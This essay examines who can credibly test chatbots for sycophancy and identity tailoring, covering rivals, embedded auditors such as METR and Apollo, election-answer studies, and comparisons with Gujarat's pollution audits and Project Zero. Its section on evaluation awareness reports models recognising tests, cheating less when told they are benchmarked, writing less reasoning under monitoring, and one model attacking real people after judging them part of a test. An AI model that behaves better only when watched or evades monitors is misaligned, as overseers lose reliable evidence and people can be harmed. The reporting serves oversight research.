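Testers need to repeat each question because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model recommends a higher minimum wage 60% of the time, whoever asks. A tester who asks once as a union member and once as a shop owner has a 24% chance of getting a yes for the union member and a no for the shop owner, which would look like tailoring. Across 100 similar questions, a hostile tester could collect about 24 such pairs from a model that treats both users alike. If the tester instead asks 1,000 times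 as each user, this model's two percentages will usually be within about four points of each other, so a gap of ten points would be good evidence of tailoring.

The tester also has a transcript of every answer. America Rising needed a cameraman in the right place to record 17 minutes of Hillary Clinton, and nobody could rerun the event to see whether she would do the same.

### Conversations the tester cannot see

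Candidates want people to hear their speeches, but a person's conversation with a chatbot normally stays between that person and the company, so testers see only the conversations they start themselves. Real users usually reveal their politics gradually, and a model with a memory feature can carry those details from one conversation to the next. Users can also set standing preferences for how the model should treat them.

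This probably makes short tests too lenient. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from interactions with a user. The researchers had people use a chatbot and then rate how closely its political explanations reflected their own views. Testers can invent long histories for their fake users, but they have to guess what real users would have told the model.

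Companies have far more to search, including internal transcripts that a rival could not search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million internal transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, so even the owner of the records can overlook something.

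Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but outsiders often cannot read it. In many cases, *Propensity Inference* (2026) studied models without access to this reasoning, or with only summaries of it. A tester may therefore know that a model changed its answer for a shop owner without knowing whether the shop was the reason.

Models also change much faster than politicians do. Jeanne Shaheen was still the person who had criticised nuclear power in 1987, even if she had changed her mind, but an answer from last year may have come from a model that nobody can use any more. Sometimes a model changes but keeps its name. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and ten other models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they had to specify that they used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, because a later update drew a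 public backlash for being "overly sycophantic".

Companies replace AI models with new versions, so a tester should record the exact version and date, and repeat the test after each release. Replacing a model lets the company fix a fault for every user at once. But the company could also train the new version on the published examples without fixing the underlying behavior, so a retest needs new questions.

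### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A candidate who sees a tracker's camera tends to choose his words more carefully, and a model that judges it is being tested may similarly behave better than it would with an ordinary user.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its own agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, which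 is about the closest a model comes to a candidate who stops talking after spotting the tracker.

Testers mostly detect such suspicions by reading what the model writes, and this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the same test could do this only with problems that would take the student six minutes. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

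A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and carry on as before, so the 96% figure does not mean that the test changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting transcripts where the model's internals showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. That was true of 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without knowing the direction and size of the change.

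Other models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

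These scores may overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked it outright whether it was being tested. The real conversations also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between the two, though it studied the behaviour of just one model in depth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because of this problem.

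A newer result points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author called the work very tentative, and it covers cheating, not political answers. But it suggests that reassuring results from older models may not apply to the newest ones.

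A candidate can see the camera, but a model has to infer from the text whether anyone is testing it, and it can be wrong. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Candidates usually behave better when they think they are on camera, but a model may behave worse when it thinks no real people are involved.

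A tester can also measure how being watched changes a model's behavior. Peralice did this by running the same task with and without one line of text. A tracker cannot get a candidate to give the same speech twice, once knowing about the camera and once not.

Tests of identity tailoring may be particularly easy for a model to spot, because few real users introduce themselves with a short biography and then ask a multiple-choice question about gun control. A model that recognised the format could give every invented user the same careful answer and still tailor its answers to real users. Testers can reduce this risk by copying the way real users write, but the company they are checking has the best collection of real messages.

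### What the terms of service forbid

A tracker has no contract with the candidate, but someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT has agreed to the company's terms of service. Anthropic's terms, which it enforced against OpenAI in 2025, forbid using Claude to build or train competitors, and OpenAI also restricts the use of its models' output. A university can work within these rules fairly easily, but they are meant to restrain rival AI companies.

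Neither restriction stops a rival from asking political questions and publishing the answers. But the rival could also train its own model on those answers, and the company being tested decides which uses are legitimate, as happened in the 2025 dispute.

Posing as many users makes the problem worse. A rival can most easily ask thousands of questions through an API, but a bare API request usually leaves out the memory and personal settings in an ordinary user's account. To test those, the rival would need many accounts in the consumer app, each with its own invented history. The company might reasonably mistake this for an attempt to copy its model. If the rival disguised the accounts to avoid being shut out, it would have to defend the disguise when it published its findings.

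### Who gains when a fault comes out?

In a two-candidate race, a disgusted supporter who stays home improves the opponent's margin by one vote, and one who switches sides improves it by two. A rival AI company gains nothing when a customer gives up on chatbots, and a customer who switches has several companies to choose from.

Suppose company A pays for an investigation of company B, and 600,000 of B's customers leave for the three other companies in the market. A has 20 million customers, and the other two have 30 million and 10 million. If the customers who leave B split in proportion to company size, A gets a third of them, or 200,000, and its competitors get the rest without paying for anything. If the report also makes people trust chatbots in general a little less, and 1% of A's own customers leave as a result, A loses 200,000 customers, which cancels its gain.

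AI companies also have business ties that opposing candidates do not. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, but Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it would lose some money if a scandal badly damaged Claude. Many AI companies depend on the same few chip makers and cloud providers, which have little interest in a public fight between their customers.

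Sycophancy also seems to be a fault that the companies share, which gives each of them a reason to keep quiet about it in the others. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models said on average in 51% of cases that the writer was not at fault. A company that published such a figure about a competitor could expect somebody to quickly run the same posts through its own model.

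### Do users prefer flattering answers?

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 1,604 people in total. In one, people read an AI's reply to a conflict someone else had described. In the other, people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. In both, participants rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The researchers concluded that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy.

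The live experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer a flattering chatbot to one that condemns them, but the participants might have liked a balanced one just as much.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested that alternative in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots in random order, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say that it gave the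 most objective advice. The conversations were about personal dilemmas, and people may want a different kind of answer about politics.

The experiment that best matches a company's decision is by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, and changed only its system prompt. The baseline version had no special instructions, the objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two others flattered the user softly or heavily. The researchers first checked how often three of the versions agreed with a user's stated view on research questions, and how often they gave correct answers to factual questions while a user argued for a wrong one:

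| Version | Agreed with the user | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Heavily flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But the two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

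If these results hold for other models, a company has little to gain by making its chatbot more flattering, but it may annoy customers by making it less so. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, and fell when the flattery became heavy. In interviews for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for advice, some called the chatbots "pandering", while others valued the affirmation because they had nobody else to give it.

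Users may not recognise sycophancy as a fault in political conversations. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A rival that criticised a chatbot for agreeing with users too much would be criticising something that many customers took for fairness.

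A company would probably do better to publish evidence of a rival model's identity tailoring than of its general flattery. A user who enjoys a chatbot's agreement on the minimum wage might feel cheated to learn that it had told a local shop owner the opposite. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend when they learn the friend's praise was insincere, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, the company needs a model that does clearly better on the same questions. If its own model is only slightly better, it is spending money to draw attention to a fault that it would then have to fix, which would make its customers somewhat less satisfied.

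### Buyers who need correct answers

The case for using rivals as checkers is stronger when the buyer is a business or a government. A manager who buys a chatbot for 10,000 employees has to deal with its mistakes and isn't the person it flatters. To that manager, the 22-point gap in accuracy between Naveed and Fain's objective and baseline versions could matter more than how respectful the answers feel. A bank that uses a model to check loan applications needs a rejection to stand when an impatient employee pushes back. A seller with a more reliable model therefore has a good reason to show that a competitor's model changes its answers under pressure.

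Under Trump's neutrality order, a company might also win a federal contract by proving that a competitor told conservatives and liberals different things. But the government writes the neutrality standard, so a company might also win by pleasing the officials who apply it. Rivals for the same contract would have little reason to expose a slant those officials liked.

Business buyers do not always see the benefit of a less agreeable model. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across versions. An employer who judged the versions by finished emails and staff satisfaction would have had no reason to pick the objective one. Large buyers can also run their own tests, and they would probably treat a competitor's report as a sales pitch until they had reproduced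 its results.

The commercial incentive is therefore likely to be strongest for faults that cost a buyer money, such as bad code or a misread contract. It is much weaker when two private users get opposite advice about the minimum wage, because each is probably satisfied with their own answer and neither will see the other's.

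## Can independent auditors do what rivals will not?

An independent auditor has no chatbot of its own to sell, so it can report a fault that every AI company shares without embarrassing itself. But the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors admitted that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the usual cost of taking the readings, so some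 auditors were presumably making numbers up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors, and randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

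- Plants no longer chose their auditors. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of such a recheck.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

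The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agency rechecked a random sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, which probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

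Even if only one audit in five is rechecked, an auditor who cheats regularly will probably have a faked audit rechecked. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who fakes ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They found some non-experimental evidence, though, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Gujarat's auditors also had two advantages that AI auditors mostly lack. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the regulator could close a plant that exceeded it.

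### Auditors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. An outside evaluator with this kind of access is called an embedded assessor.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made its own argument for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch faults that cause trouble during development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the point is sound.

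Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had given employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team uses company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

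A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, describe their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the programme.

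| Auditor and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Serious risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
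| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one large training run | Records of the run and versions of the model from different stages | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
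| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Model internals | Some findings public, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than the one Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce agreed that its own access was not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

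Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee's offhand remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a remark that is accurate but embarrassing. Both assessors can say publicly when OpenAI refuses them something. This should discourage unreasonable refusals, because readers may wonder what OpenAI is protecting.

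### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has some record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In a May review of Anthropic's case that one of its models posed very little risk, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

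METR took a similar line in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A checker that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have raised the threshold, while someone trying to harm the company would probably have emphasized it and left out the low risk.

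However, readers have to take much of METR's latest work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

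Anthropic had more formal power over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR in October. The company could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing, probably because the three reviewers had read only its internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more of its secrets. An auditor with deeper access can therefore reach better-informed conclusions but may be able to show less of the evidence for them.

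*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

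Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the new terms do not affect the social ties. METR has criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but we don't know what an auditor without such ties would have written with the same access.

Payment is less of a worry for METR and Transluce than it was for auditors under Gujarat's old system, whom the plants paid directly. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access and computing credits, and Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who audits them, and OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part. Nobody makes unannounced visits to repeat the assessors' work.

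### What the White House and Illinois require

Six companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Grok. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be much like Gujarat's before the experiment.

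Illinois has gone further by writing audits into law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary commitment, but it doesn't stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for more than a decade when Duflo and colleagues found how unreliable they were.

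The new auditors will also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because the companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR often has to judge whether an argument is convincing, whereas a Gujarat auditor could compare a reading with a legal limit.

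This is less of a problem for identity tailoring. A company could promise that its model will give a union member and a shop owner the same recommendation on the minimum wage, and an auditor could test this. People would still argue over borderline answers, but the promise is much easier to check than a claim that a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Keeping the questions secret

If an auditor sends test questions to a company, the company may train its next model on them, deliberately or not. To prevent this, Google DeepMind began a pilot in August 2026 that it describes as the first double-blind evaluation of a leading company's private model. Its partners in the pilot include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks.

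*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how such an evaluation works. Google puts a model from its Gemini Flash Lite series into a sealed computing environment, and the evaluator puts in the questions. The evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google cannot see the questions. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm this.

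This would be useful for political tests, because an auditor could put the same questions to every new version of a model without Google's staff learning what they were. The model could still recognise a test, since it processes every question. Google also supplies the computers, so the auditor has to trust both the cryptography and Google's hardware. Isaac and colleagues did not name the subjects of the benchmarks they used.

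### Who is checking political answers?

None of the embedded assessors has named political answers or sycophancy as a subject. Transluce probably comes closest, because it is reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation and can run some tests of its own. Earlier outside testing had similar priorities. The external assessments OpenAI listed for GPT-5 covered long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and hacking. The Illinois law resembles California's, which deals with catastrophic risk, so its auditors are unlikely to spend much time on how models answer questions about political issues such as the minimum wage.

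Those priorities are sensible, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm than one that flatters a shop owner. But they leave testing for identity tailoring to any outsiders who choose to do it.

Outsiders need less privileged access for this than for most of what Apollo and METR study. Ordinary users see the finished model's answers, so the finished model is the right thing to test. Inside access would help mainly with studying real users' long conversations.

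### Testing election answers from outside

Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) ran an unusually large outside test of political information. It paid Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, to put voters' questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. The researchers took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were closer to what real users ask than the invented biographies in many sycophancy tests.

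In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers had a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described another review, of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, which found error rates as high as 48%. These figures are hard to compare, partly because a whole guide has more room for mistakes than a single answer.

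McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic disputed the conditions of the IFPG test. The researchers had asked some questions through Anthropic's API, and the company said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

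Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because most voters use the website and a bare API request leaves out some of Claude's standing instructions. IFPG's comparison answers the objection well if the sample was large enough, but the comparison was internal, so readers have to trust the nonprofit. Anthropic could have tested the objection by asking Claude the same questions on its website and publishing the results. It would have had to do so quickly, because it has recently changed Claude's standing instructions for voting advice.

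One part of IFPG's test came close to comparing how chatbots treat different audiences. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked voting questions in both English and Spanish. The AI products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English. That is a serious difference in treatment, but it does not show whether the products changed the opinions they expressed, because IFPG did not ask for opinions on policies.

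IFPG sells no chatbot, but its test was still one-sided. The researchers asked about popular attacks on Democratic candidates and had no matching questions about attacks on Republicans. They found that these questions led the products to cite fewer reference sites and more partisan ones. Without the Republican questions, nobody can tell from this test whether the products treat attacks on the two parties alike.

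### NPR's three voters

NPR also ran its own, much smaller test, which came closer to checking whether chatbots tailor answers to a user's identity. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR reporters asked five chatbots about New York races while posing as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

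All five chatbots refused at first to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, often including a claim to be "in a hurry", ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, and Gemini refused all three.

OpenAI said the test was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of Claude's American conversations in a week in late September. Only Anthropic could have produced that figure, and requests may well have become more common as the election approached. But neither reply explains why a chatbot should refuse to recommend candidates and then do it for someone in a hurry.

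The lists are weak evidence of identity tailoring. If one voter wants abortion rights protected and another opposes gun regulations, an honest helper would point them to different candidates. The liberal and the conservative also lived in different parts of the state, so their ballots would have had different legislative races. A better test would have given both voters the same address, asked whether a particular gun law was a good idea, and repeated each conversation many times.

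Companies that sell AI security services also test models. In December 2026 one of them, the startup Gray Swan, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan gains if customers think agents are dangerous, but it has less reason than a rival developer to favour one model over another.

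### Do companies improve after an audit names them?

The best-known evidence that they do is now quite old, and concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. They published the error rates for darker-skinned women in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

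| Company | In the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | n/a | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | n/a | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a lot within months, and Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had measured the first time, did worse than any of them. Publicity is the obvious explanation, but the study can't quite prove it, because Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. Amazon complained that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product, much as Anthropic later complained about the API.

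A company could fix this fault without annoying anyone, because no customer wanted the software to misjudge darker-skinned women. Fixing sycophancy could annoy some users, because they prefer flattering answers. A company named in an audit of sycophancy might therefore accept a week of bad publicity rather than make its chatbot less agreeable.

The election tests are newer, and so far the evidence of what the companies changed comes mostly from the companies themselves. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said the same of Claude's responses to requests for voting advice. To find out whether publicity helped, someone would have to put IFPG's questions to the updated products and to others that IFPG had not named, such as Grok and Meta AI.

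### Auditors compared with rivals

An auditor has a weaker motive than a rival to find faults, but a more balanced one. METR has no customers to win by finding a fault in Claude, so it might stop looking sooner than OpenAI would. It can also report that Claude did well without helping a competitor. The second-year pay scheme in Duflo and colleagues' study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy could make them try harder without making them hostile, because they would gain by catching real faults and lose by inventing them.

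Auditors get more access than rivals do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. No company would give a competitor that much access. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't even complete their second agreement to test each other's public models.

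Rivals have more experience than auditors in building and testing these systems, and can reuse tests they wrote for their own models. Auditors have to recruit from the same small field, which is one reason for the friendships that worry Gyges. Access does not make up for a lack of skill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, put similar weight on evaluators' expertise and on repeatable tests. For political answers, though, expertise in scheming models may matter less than knowing how to write a fair survey question, and university pollsters are probably better at that than METR or OpenAI.

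A rival is freer to publish than an embedded assessor, as long as it has used only the public product and followed the terms of service. The embedded assessor has to send its report to the company first and may lose its best evidence. An outside tester like IFPG avoids both restrictions, but the company can dismiss its results by pointing to conditions that only the company can see.

An outside group could already run a decent test of identity tailoring. It could ask a model 100 political questions, each 100 times as a union member and 100 times as a shop owner. This would produce 20,000 answers per model, or 140,000 for seven models, slightly fewer than IFPG had collected by late October. If the model treated both users alike, chance would rarely produce an average gap between them of more than about 1.4 percentage points. The test would miss any tailoring that depends on months of remembered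 conversations, which the group would need the company's help to detect.

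## What rules would make a rival's findings trustworthy?

An AI company could run the same test on a competitor's model, but it would choose the questions, grade the answers and hope to win customers from a bad result. Other industries have dealt with this problem for longer. Google's security researchers publish flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's software, companies report each other's advertisements, and some investors make money by exposing fraud.

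### Google's Project Zero

Project Zero is a team of Google employees who look for security flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products. When they find one, they send the maker a detailed technical description. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details then, unless the maker promises to release one within another 14 days. The 90-day deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

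The team's researchers had previously let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019, since updated). Companies have been much more reliable under the deadline. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a fix was available.

A fixed deadline also makes it harder for Google to time a release to hurt a competitor or favor a partner. The team had extended the deadline in only ten cases. It applies the same deadline to Google's products and normally gives Google's other staff no early access to its reports on other companies.

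There is good evidence that the team does this in practice. In 2025 it began naming the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw (Willis, 2025). On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that makers had not fixed by the deadline. Five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. An opposition research group would not normally publish a list on which its own party's candidates did worst.

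The rules do not control whom the team investigates. On the same date, 33 of the 44 open reports still within their deadline concerned Apple products. Schoen (2022) wrote that individual researchers choose nearly all the targets, so this may only reflect a researcher's interest in how Apple's software handles images. But a company could follow every publication rule and still focus mostly on one competitor.

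Schoen also compared how quickly companies fixed the flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Google took 44 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Linux, the open-source operating system, took 25. The average for all makers fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those from 2021, although Schoen warned that the samples were small and that a change of targets could have affected the figures. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies fix the flaws it reports first, at the expense of those reported without a deadline, so the deadline may have partly moved effort from one flaw to another.

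The team's work has led to at least one serious dispute. In August 2019 it described how hacked websites had broken into visitors' iPhones. *Apple Accuses Google of ‘Stoking Fear Among All iPhone Users’* (Segarra, 2019) summarised the account as saying the attack might have compromised thousands of users a week for two years. Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) replied that the attack had affected fewer than a dozen websites, all focused on the Uighur community, and had lasted roughly two months. Google stood by its research. Forbes reported that the same sites had also attacked Android and Windows users, whom Google's post had not mentioned, though it was unclear whether Google had known about those attacks.

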